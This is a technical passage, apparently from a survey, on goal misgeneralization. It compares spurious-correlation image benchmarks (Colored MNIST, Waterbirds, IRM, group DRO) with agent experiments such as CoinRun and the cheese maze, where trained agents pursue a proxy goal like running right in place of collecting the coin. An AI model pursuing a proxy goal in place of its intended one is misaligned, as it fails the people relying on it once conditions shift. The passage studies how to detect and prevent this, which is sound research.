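The failure was milder with real networks. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 clearly beat standard training on the original Colored MNIST, but that the two did about equally well on images that followed the counterexample. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM, run with its inventors' code, also did no better than standard training on another set of coloured digits, although a greyscale model worked perfectly.

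IRM trains a model to use the digit in the setting its inventors chose, but changing the labels, the number of classes or the correlation can remove much of its advantage. Anyone who claims that a training method prevents goal misgeneralization should repeat the test with other correlation strengths and more than two candidate goals.

### Choosing a model without test data

Every training method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone must choose before training. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related method, lists the hyperparameters behind IRM's published result, which came from a random search over 50 trials and include a penalty weight of about 91,257. According to Kamath and colleagues, the search kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training sets and the test set, whereas the settings for standard training were arbitrary. The test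 data therefore helped to select the IRM network but not the network it was compared with.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. For each method they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, picked the best by one of three rules, and repeated the whole study three times. These are their accuracies on the Colored MNIST test set with reversed colours:

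| Data used to choose the model | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sets | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training set in turn, after training on the other | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test distribution | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The first two rules for choosing a model fail because of the benchmark's design. On held-out images from the training sets, a model that uses colour is more accurate than one that uses the digit, so choosing the most accurate model selects the one that uses colour. Leaving out one training set doesn't help, because the model that uses colour is also more accurate on that set. Leaving one out also gives IRM only one training set, so it has no differences between sets to learn from.

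The third rule raised standard training's score by 20 points without any change to the method. IRM gained far more, so its penalty does produce digit-based networks among the candidates, but they are hard to recognize without test data. Kamath and colleagues tried choosing the network that scored best on IRM's training objective. On the original Colored MNIST, the chosen network had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero.

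Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the same comparison for nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Whichever selection rule they used, no method beat the average accuracy of standard training by more than one point. They do not claim that improvement is impossible, and 20 trials per method is a modest hyperparameter search. They recommend that anyone proposing a method also specify how to choose its hyperparameters, and they consider selection on test data invalid for benchmarking.

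Their summary figure for standard training on Colored MNIST is 52.0%, which looks like chance performance. It is the mean of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, the accuracies with each of the three sets used in turn as the test set. In the first two cases, the training data included the set with reversed colours, which made colour nearly useless as a predictor. Averaging over test conditions can hide the failure an experiment is meant to detect, so an agent study should report each condition separately.

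Waterbirds has a milder version of the selection problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels to tune hyperparameters, even those that train without them. This tuning can matter more than the method. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that a poor choice of hyperparameters, even from a carefully chosen range, could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%.

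Return on fresh levels from the training generator is an equally poor guide for choosing among agents. To tell an agent with the intended goal from one with a proxy goal, researchers need distinguishing levels, where even optimal pursuit of the proxy goal can do badly by the intended goal. If they use these levels to pick the agent, they can no longer use them as an independent test. So they should fix the rule for choosing hyperparameters and stopping times before running any agent on those levels, and give the baseline an equally large search. They can also report every agent they trained instead of the best one, as Kamath and colleagues did with 100 runs that used random hyperparameters.

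### What a low score leaves open

A network can fail on waterbirds in a forest because it never learned what waterbirds look like, or because it learned this and gave the forest more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two explanations by testing networks on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey. All the networks started from pretraining on ImageNet and then went through standard training on one of four versions of the data. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

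| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in all images | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained on no images with mismatched backgrounds, and it misclassified most of the birds in its worst group. When the backgrounds were removed, it classified the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It could tell the birds apart, so its errors came from relying on the background.

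The network in the last row of the table is a useful control because it had learned nothing about forests or lakes from the Waterbirds data. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%, about the same as with a 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently lower the score as much as a spurious correlation does. An agent that fails after the coin has moved may likewise be reacting to an unfamiliar scene. To rule this out, the experimenter can train a second agent on levels where the coin's position varies and test both agents on the same levels.

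Kirichenko and colleagues then showed that retraining only a classifier's final layer can substantially raise its worst-group accuracy. Most image classifiers consist of many layers that compute features and a final linear layer that weighs them. They trained a network in the standard way, discarded the final layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on held-out data in which all groups were equally common. For Waterbirds, they used images from the validation set, whose smallest groups have 133 images each, so a balanced subset contains 532. They fitted the layer on ten random subsets and averaged the weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, but only from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

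In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied this repair to networks trained with different methods, including group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, but group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Across all their datasets, the specialized methods were at most one or two points better than standard training after the repair. A high score for group DRO is therefore mainly evidence of better weighting in the last layer, and little evidence that the network has learned better features.

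These Waterbirds networks were pretrained, so they may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images, with a simple digit as the spurious half and a harder picture as the intended half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new final layer could still classify the intended half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it was less accurate when that half was a photograph of a car or truck. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the new layer did almost as well on photographs as a network trained without the spurious half.

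This qualifies the finding of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues that networks use only the simpler half. Their randomization test measured which half determined the answer, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. The repair is also a limited test, because the balanced images supply counterexamples that the original training lacked. If it succeeds, the earlier layers contained the information, but the original network may not have used it.

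Both tests can be adapted to agents. The experimenter can remove whatever the proxy goal refers to and see whether the agent then pursues the intended goal. Removal can mislead, however. In the stacked images, the network may classify a blank top half as a one, since a one has fewer white pixels than a zero. The experimenter can also retrain only the last layer of the policy network on levels where the two goals conflict. If a little retraining produces the intended behaviour, the agent meets Shah, Varma and colleagues' provisional test of capability, and its earlier failure is better described as goal misgeneralization than as incompetence.

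### What pretraining contributes

Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network strongly affected the quality of the features, while strong regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, made little difference on most benchmarks. Networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. With ConvNext, a more recent image network than ResNet-50, standard training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Larger pretrained networks can do well even without last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, for example, the large DINOv2 network scored 20 points higher than the small one.

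These gains probably come largely from the resemblance between the benchmark images and the pretraining images. Izmailov and colleagues also used satellite photographs, which look nothing like ImageNet images, and their best accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world was 50%. That task is also harder because it has 62 classes and its test images are from later years than its training images. Still, a near-perfect score on Waterbirds doesn't guarantee robustness on images unlike those used in pretraining.

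A network's score on Waterbirds can thus rise considerably with no change to the training method or the training set. The same could happen with agents built on pretrained vision or language models. Comparing two training methods is informative only if both start from the same pretrained network. A run from random weights would also help show whether the agent learned the intended feature from its training levels or from pretraining.

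### When benchmarks disagree

Two benchmarks that both measure resistance to shortcuts should rank training methods in a similar order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies and found that the rankings often differ. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of images for testing generalization across contexts, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining had the best published score on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the two don't disagree because one had become too easy.

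Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. For the last requirement they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with extra weight on small groups, and compared how probable each network made the correct labels in the worst test group:

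K = log [P(labels | reweighted network) / P(labels | standard network)].

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. The strength of the correlation alone would not show this, since a network that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for their version of Colored MNIST. MultiNLI had a K of −0.15 and also failed the third requirement, which fits the group counts, since few sentence pairs contain a negation word. ImageNetBG, a benchmark on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements.

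They advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best result or tied for it on five of the eight datasets tested. The gains were mostly small, and on one dataset the recommended method scored almost eight points lower than a method chosen by its average over valid benchmarks. K is therefore more convincing as a diagnosis of what a benchmark measures than as a guide to choosing a method.

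The same diagnosis is easy to run in an agent experiment. The designer trains a second agent with extra weight on levels where the two goals call for different behavior, then compares both agents on new levels of that kind. If the second agent does no better, the spurious correlation is probably not what makes the task hard, and the environment is a poor test of methods for preventing goal misgeneralization.

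Similarity between benchmarks can also make a result look more general than it is. Joshi and colleagues note that the standard image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, both have two classes, two groups per class and a spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. They built datasets with four classes and 8 or 16 groups, and trained over 5,000 models with eight methods for improving worst-group accuracy. All the methods had more trouble when there were more groups. With more classes, it was harder to improve worst-group accuracy without losing average accuracy.

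How quickly a network learns the spurious feature matters most for methods that have to guess the groups, often from a first network's early mistakes. Joshi and colleagues compared two versions of one dataset. The network learned the spurious feature earlier in one version than in the other, but in both it learned that feature before the intended one. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples the first network got wrong, had a worst-group accuracy of 63.5% on the early version and 55.8% on the later one. A second method of this type also did worse on the later version, but a third did slightly better.

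Many agent experiments also pair one intended goal with one conspicuous proxy, such as the end of a level. A method that works by detecting shortcuts learned early may pass every test of this kind and still miss a proxy that the agent learns later. Designers can find out when the proxy goal first appears by saving copies of the agent during training and testing each on levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. They should then include at least one environment in which the proxy goal appears late.

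## How is the design carried over to reinforcement learning?

Experiments on goal misgeneralization have the same two stages as an image benchmark. The experimenter first trains an agent on levels where pursuing a proxy goal earns the same or nearly the same reward as pursuing the intended goal, then tests it on levels where the two goals require different behaviour. The table shows the corresponding parts of the two designs, using the video game CoinRun as the example.

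| Image benchmark | Agent experiment | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Level | One generated obstacle course |
| Label | Reward | 10 points for touching the coin |
| Intended feature | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal | Run to the right-hand end |
| Minority group | Distinguishing levels | Levels where running right can miss the coin |
| Decorrelated test set | Deployment levels | Levels with the coin in a random place |

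None of these matches is exact. An image is one input with one answer, whereas a level can last a hundred steps or more, with a new observation and action at each. In their general framework, Shah and colleagues instead treat an observation or a history of observations as the input, an action as the output, and single steps as the training data. A level is then more like a batch of related images. For questions about goals, the whole level is the better unit, because a single step to the right is consistent with any goal that lies to the right.

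A classifier is trained on the right answer for each image, whatever it predicted, but a reward only scores what the agent did, so an agent that runs past a coin gets no signal that it missed one. Rewards are also harder to interpret than accuracies, because accuracy can be compared with 100% and with the score for guessing, while the best attainable return varies from level to level.

Anyone can check a photograph for a spurious feature, such as water, before training. A proxy goal, however, is a hypothesis about an agent's behaviour, and more than one may fit. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be moving right or heading for a tall wall. Their further tests favoured "move right", but for their main claim they only needed to show that some plausible proxy fits what the agent does.

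### CoinRun

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The ordinary game also puts it there, so the correlation already existed and the experimenters only had to remove it at test.

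The agents were convolutional networks that chose actions from the pixels of the screen. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the end, so training could not distinguish the goal "get the coin" from "run to the end".

At test time, the experimenters put the coin in a random reachable place and gave the agent no further training. It still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The result was consistent across random seeds.

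Low test reward alone would not have shown goal misgeneralization, since an agent that falls into a pit also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured the rates of two outcomes separately. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, using levels like those in training. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent reached the end without the coin, using levels with a randomly placed coin.

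The second rate needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores the randomly placed coin will still run into it if the coin lies on the route to the end. The experimenters therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. On the balanced Waterbirds test set, the baseline is known to be 50%, the score of a classifier that uses only the background. The invisible coin calculation resembles the randomization test on the stacked images, which also removes the information about the intended feature to see how much the outcome changes.

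Even the agent that had only ever seen the coin at the end showed goal misgeneralization less often than this baseline, so although it had a strong tendency to ignore the coin, it did not behave exactly as if the coin were absent. The coin may have attracted it slightly. Or a coin in an unfamiliar place may have made the agent die or get stuck more often, and such runs do not count as goal misgeneralization.

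The image benchmark closest to CoinRun is the version of Waterbirds with a 100% correlation between bird and background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports the usual test on this version, in which the classifier has to identify the kind of bird, and a reversed test, in which it has to identify the background. Because the correlation is perfect, both tasks have the same training labels. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level could have given the same rewards in training, and would have been satisfied with the agent's behaviour at test. Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

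### The cheese maze

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on mazes with the cheese at random spots. The agent went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues then weakened the correlation by training a series of agents, each with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the upper right corner. The regions ranged from a single square to about 15 squares on each side. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner reliably leads to the cheese only when the region is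 a single square.

To weaken the correlation, the CoinRun experiment varied how often the coin was away from its usual place, and a displaced coin could be anywhere. The maze experiment instead varied how far the cheese could be from its usual place. Waterbirds has no equivalent of this distance, because an image's background either matches the bird or doesn't. The comparison suggests that an agent can learn more from a few widely scattered counterexamples than from many near the usual place, but this is tentative because the games differ in other ways too.

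Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined these agents more closely, mainly the one trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner run together at first and then fork at what the researchers call a decision square. In others, the paths never fork, so the agent doesn't have to choose.

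The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the usual region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so despite a strong location proxy, it achieved the intended goal in most of the mazes where it had to choose. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for path length.

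One agent can thus pursue the intended goal in some levels and the proxy goal in others. A verdict of "misgeneralized" or "not misgeneralized" loses this information, so Brown and Young designed their maze experiments to keep it. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then placed them in mazes with two objects. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they ran an agent 100 times and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The first two counts show how strongly the agent prefers one object over the other, like the shares in a cue-conflict test on images. Runs that reached neither object are counted separately so that an inability to reach the objects isn't mistaken for a preference.

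Langosco and colleagues built two more environments. In one, colour and shape point to different objects. In the other, agents trained to open chests collect more keys than they need.

### When the failure can occur

In Langosco and colleagues' view, goal misgeneralization requires both varied training and a proxy that diverges from the intended goal at test. Without varied training, agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that fail when anything changes, which leaves the agents incompetent. A proxy is necessary because the agent succeeds in training, so whatever it pursues must have earned it a high reward there. Only the proxy condition has a clear counterpart in image benchmarks, since a classifier shows no skill separate from the rule it follows.

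Both conditions are easy to meet, as Langosco and colleagues say, because almost every practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They expect an agent to adopt a proxy if it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because it provides feedback more often. For example, the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests.

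Greater diversity therefore has opposite effects depending on what varies. Varied layouts make the agent's skills robust, which the failure requires, but varied coin positions make the proxy less reliable, which makes the failure less likely. Describing the training set only as "100,000 diverse levels" leaves out what stayed the same in all of them, which is more important.

### Which levels tell two goals apart

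*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the last two rows of the correspondence table a formal definition. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ under the intended goal, and let Ṽ(π, θ) be its expected return on the same level under the proxy goal. Then

- level θ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes Ṽ(π, θ) also maximizes V(π, θ);
- level θ is *C-distinguishing*, for a number C ≥ 0, if some policy that maximizes Ṽ(π, θ) has V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C.

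Regret is the best return attainable on a level minus the return the agent gets. On a non-distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally and still have zero regret under the intended goal, so training on that level gives it no incentive to stop pursuing the proxy. On a C-distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal optimally can produce regret greater than C under the intended goal. Regret compares the agent's return with the best attainable on the same level, and the earlier definitions of goal misgeneralization lack such a reference value.

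Every level belongs to one of the two classes when C = 0, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither. In those levels, pursuing the proxy goal loses some intended reward, though no more than C. The definitions deliberately count only the intended reward lost by pursuing the proxy goal, not the proxy reward lost by pursuing the intended goal, because training gives the intended reward.

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case has α close to 0 and β close to 1. In CoinRun, α = 0 if the coin is always at the end of the level in training. In Waterbirds, the corresponding shares of images with a mismatched background are 5% in training and 50% at test. The definition assumes that the reward remains correct on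 distinguishing levels, just as the image benchmarks assume that the labels of the minority groups are correct.

A small example shows how levels differ from images. An agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put. Every episode lasts 20 steps, whether or not the agent has found the coin. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first enters the cell with the coin, and the proxy goal would give one when it first enters cell 10. The discount factor is 0.99. In training, the coin is always in cell 10. The table compares the best possible policy with one that moves right to cell 10 and stays there.

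| Position of the coin | Best return | Return from running right | Type of level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 10, at the end | 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 | 0.93 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cell 6, on the way | 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 | 0.97 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cell 0, behind the start | 0.99 | 0 | C-distinguishing for every C below 0.99 |

In the second row, the experimenter has moved the coin from the end to cell 6, but this doesn't distinguish the two goals. Every shortest path from cell 2 to cell 10 passes through cell 6, so an agent that only runs right still picks up the coin on its fourth step, as early as possible. An experimenter who saw this might conclude that the agent wants coins. Only a coin in cell 0 or cell 1, to the left of where the agent starts, distinguishes the goals.

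Suppose the experimenter now places the coin at random in one of the ten cells other than the start. The coin is away from the end in nine cases out of ten, but only two of the ten levels are distinguishing, so β is 0.2. An agent that always runs right and ignores the coin still collects it in 80% of these levels. This looks like partial success, and only a baseline such as the invisible coin shows that the agent is not pursuing the coin.

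The two rules give different answers on any image whose two features conflict, so in Waterbirds the error rate of a classifier that uses only the background is exactly the share of such images in the test set. In a game level, however, an agent can take many actions, and one path can serve two goals, so displacing the coin is necessary but not sufficient to separate the goals. Mini and colleagues therefore discarded the mazes without a decision square. Other experimenters can do the same, or report results separately for the levels that distinguish the goals.

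An agent with the proxy goal can still do well when the coin is in cell 0. It could run to the end in 8 steps, turn round and reach the coin on step 18, for a return of 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84. This policy is optimal for the proxy goal and falls only about 0.15 short of the best return for the intended goal. The paper's full term is therefore "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The definition requires only that some optimal policy for the proxy does badly on the intended goal, and training may or may not produce that policy.

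The classification also depends on when an episode ends. If touching the coin ended the episode, as it does in CoinRun, an agent in the corridor could never get past a coin in cell 6, and no policy would earn the proxy reward. All policies would then tie for the best proxy return, including one that stands still at the start and never gets the coin. The level would therefore count as distinguishing, even though an agent that runs right would still collect the coin. On a wider CoinRun level, an agent that planned to reach the end would have to jump over any coin in its path. Real agents apparently don't do this, since they missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline. They behave more like an agent with a habit of moving right than like an optimal planner trying to reach the end. So it is worth checking test levels with an actual agent that pursues the proxy, as well as with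 the definition.

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy. A maze with the cheese two squares from the corner is distinguishing if the proxy is "go to the corner and stay there", and an agent trained on many such levels should abandon that proxy. The same maze may not be distinguishing if the proxy is "go to the upper right region and take any cheese nearby". The location proxy persisted in the widened mazes, which fits the second description better. An experimenter who reports a value for α should therefore say which proxy it refers to, and remember that the agent may have learned a different one.

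### A training method carried over

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapted invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that looks for features on which one classifier is best for every training set. They replaced training sets with domains, which are families of levels that differ in some irrelevant respect, and the loss with the expected return R_d in domain d. The aim is to

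maximize Σ_d R_d(π∘Φ) over Φ and π, provided that π maximizes R_d(·∘Φ) for every d.

Here Φ turns an observation into features, and π turns the features into an action. If the best response to a feature differs between domains, a policy that uses the feature generally can't be optimal in all of them.

IRM's practical version replaces the condition with a penalty, whereas Sonar and colleagues set up a game. Each domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of the policies' scores for each action. They update one policy at a time to improve the average policy's return in that policy's domain, while the others stay fixed. When changing any single policy can no longer improve the return in its domain, the average policy is invariant, under mild technical assumptions. In most of their experiments, they passed the observations on unchanged instead of training Φ, so π had to learn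 what to ignore.

In their grid-world test, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. It trained on 48 small levels, half with red keys and half with green ones, and the test levels had grey keys. The program represents colours as numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey was the colour furthest from those in training. A robot that reaches the goal after t steps earns 1 − 0.9t/250, and one that runs out of time earns nothing. The figures are average rewards over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the grey keys:

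| Training method | Red keys | Green keys | Grey keys (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on all levels together | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| Invariant policy optimization | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The gain of 0.05 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.04. The smaller spread between runs is more noticeable. It is also unclear what went wrong with the grey keys. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to about 17 steps. An average of 0.80 could mean that the robot succeeded as quickly as before in 85% of the levels and failed in the rest, or that it always succeeded but took about 56 steps.

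In training, red and green keys opened doors equally well, so colour did not predict the reward and the robot had no proxy goal to adopt. Testing it with a key of an unfamiliar colour therefore does not test goal misgeneralization. A closer match to Colored MNIST would have two keys in each level, with colour predicting which one opens the door more reliably in one domain than in the other.

Another of their experiments has a real spurious feature. The task is to control a simple linear system whose state consists of 20 numbers. The controller observes this state in two encodings, one that is the same in all domains and a much longer one that changes from domain to domain. Either encoding predicts the right action well within a single domain, but only the first still does in a new one. With two training domains, ordinary gradient descent led to an average cost of 97.7 in new domains, and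 the invariant method reduced it to 78.8. With ten, the costs were 68.8 and 43.2. A controller that observes the true state has a cost of 32.1. The invariant method clearly helps here, but it improves the controller's skill in a task that involves no rival goal.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. Such a method cannot distinguish reaching the coin from running right in the fully correlated version of CoinRun, because running right earns the full reward in every domain one could form from its levels. The method needs domains where running right fails at different rates, for instance one with the coin behind the start in 1% of levels and another with it there in 5%. Ordinary training on the same levels would also include these counterexamples, so it is the right baseline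 for judging whether the invariance condition adds anything.

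## How many counterexamples does training need, and can it seek them out?

A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut fails, such as a waterbird in a forest or a coin behind the agent's starting point. Standard training does badly on Waterbirds even though 5% of the images are counterexamples, but CoinRun agents improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the levels. Standard training uses counterexamples only as often as they occur in the data, while other methods give them more weight or search for them.

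### What a small share achieves

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000 levels, the agents ran past it to the end far less often than when it was never placed randomly. Larger shares reduced this behavior further. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so even fewer levels might have been enough.

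Only some of these 2,000 levels were evidence against running right, because an agent that runs right picks up many displaced coins on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained only with the coin at the end got the coin in 59% of levels where it was placed at random. If the same rate applied here, an agent running right would have missed the coin in only about 0.8% of the training levels.

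When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels that were counterexamples. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level. The 20% is a distance, and in most training levels the coin was short of the very end. This result weakens the idea, suggested by the cheese maze, that counterexamples near the usual place teach an agent little. But Shah and colleagues used a different game and training algorithm from the maze experiment, and a network with memory, so it is unclear why the results differ.

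*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports tests of much smaller shares in three simulated mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and the proxy goal also values collecting keys. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The rare ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

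The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal can do badly on the intended goal. Ordinary training here is domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed generator throughout training.

| Setting | Counterexamples in training | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% of images | 60% worst-group accuracy with default settings |
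| CoinRun | Random coin in 2% of levels | Much less goal misgeneralization than with none |
| Cheese in the Corner | Varied | Goal misgeneralization until the share reaches about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Varied | Goal misgeneralization until the share reaches about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Varied | Little goal misgeneralization from about 1% |

Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so their low returns were not mainly due to incompetence.

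The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they stand for very different numbers of examples. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, which the network sees repeatedly. A maze agent trains on about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, if each of the 256 parallel copies of the game gets a new level every 128 steps. One percent of those is about 16,000 levels, which was not enough in Cheese in the Corner.

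Waterbirds networks and maze agents also fail in different ways. A Waterbirds network can memorize its counterexamples and still fail on new ones. The maze agents had little chance to memorize because they rarely saw the same level twice. Their rare counterexample levels came from the same generator as the test levels, so an agent that failed on the test levels was probably still failing on the counterexamples in training too.

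A threshold also depends on how easily the network picks up each feature. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and six marking the dish. The researchers added the extra dish grids to encourage the dish proxy. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when counterexamples were a small share of the training data, and adding copies made it much more likely to fail. The 1% threshold is therefore specific to the encoding with six dish grids.

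Longer training lowers the threshold somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training was less robust even after 1,500 million steps than most of the level-selecting methods were after 200 million.

### Why rare counterexamples have little effect

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, where returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and on such a level a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall more than C short of the best intended return. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that is optimal for the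 proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best intended return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole return. Its average losses are therefore

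- in training, at most α · 1 ≤ ε;
- in deployment, more than β · C.

The eleven-cell corridor shows the size of the effect. Suppose the coin is in cell 0, behind the agent, in 1% of the training levels and 90% of the deployment levels, and at the right-hand end in the rest. These are the average returns:

| | Best policy | Running right and staying there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.010 |
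| Deployment | 0.984 | 0.093 | 0.891 |

If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average return, it can stop at a policy that runs right, which loses only 0.0099. In deployment, that policy gets less than a tenth of the attainable return. If the coin were in cell 0 in 10% of the training levels, running right would lose 0.099 on average, and training would have to continue.

The theorem shows only that the failure is possible. A policy that always fetches the coin is at least as acceptable, and inductive bias determines which one training finds. The theorem also doesn't predict the thresholds of 1% and 10%, because no one knows ε in a real training run. It is consistent with the benefit of longer training, which should reduce ε.

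The same arithmetic applies to classifiers, since a Waterbirds network that stops training at 5% error may have learned only the background rule. This does not explain why a network that goes on to fit every training image still fails.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

If average loss makes rare groups unimportant, one remedy is to stop averaging across groups. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

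minimize over θ the largest L_g(θ) among the groups g,

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It multiplies the weight by exp(η · loss) whenever it draws an example from that group, with η as a step size, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The larger a group's weight, the more its examples change the network.

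With default settings, minimizing the largest group loss did no better than standard training. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in every group. There is then almost nothing left to minimize, although the network still fails on new images of waterbirds on land.

Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The network then has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective affects which ones. Standard training gives up the small groups because they hardly affect the average. Group DRO can't do that. These are worst-group accuracies on test data:

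| Dataset | Regularization | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
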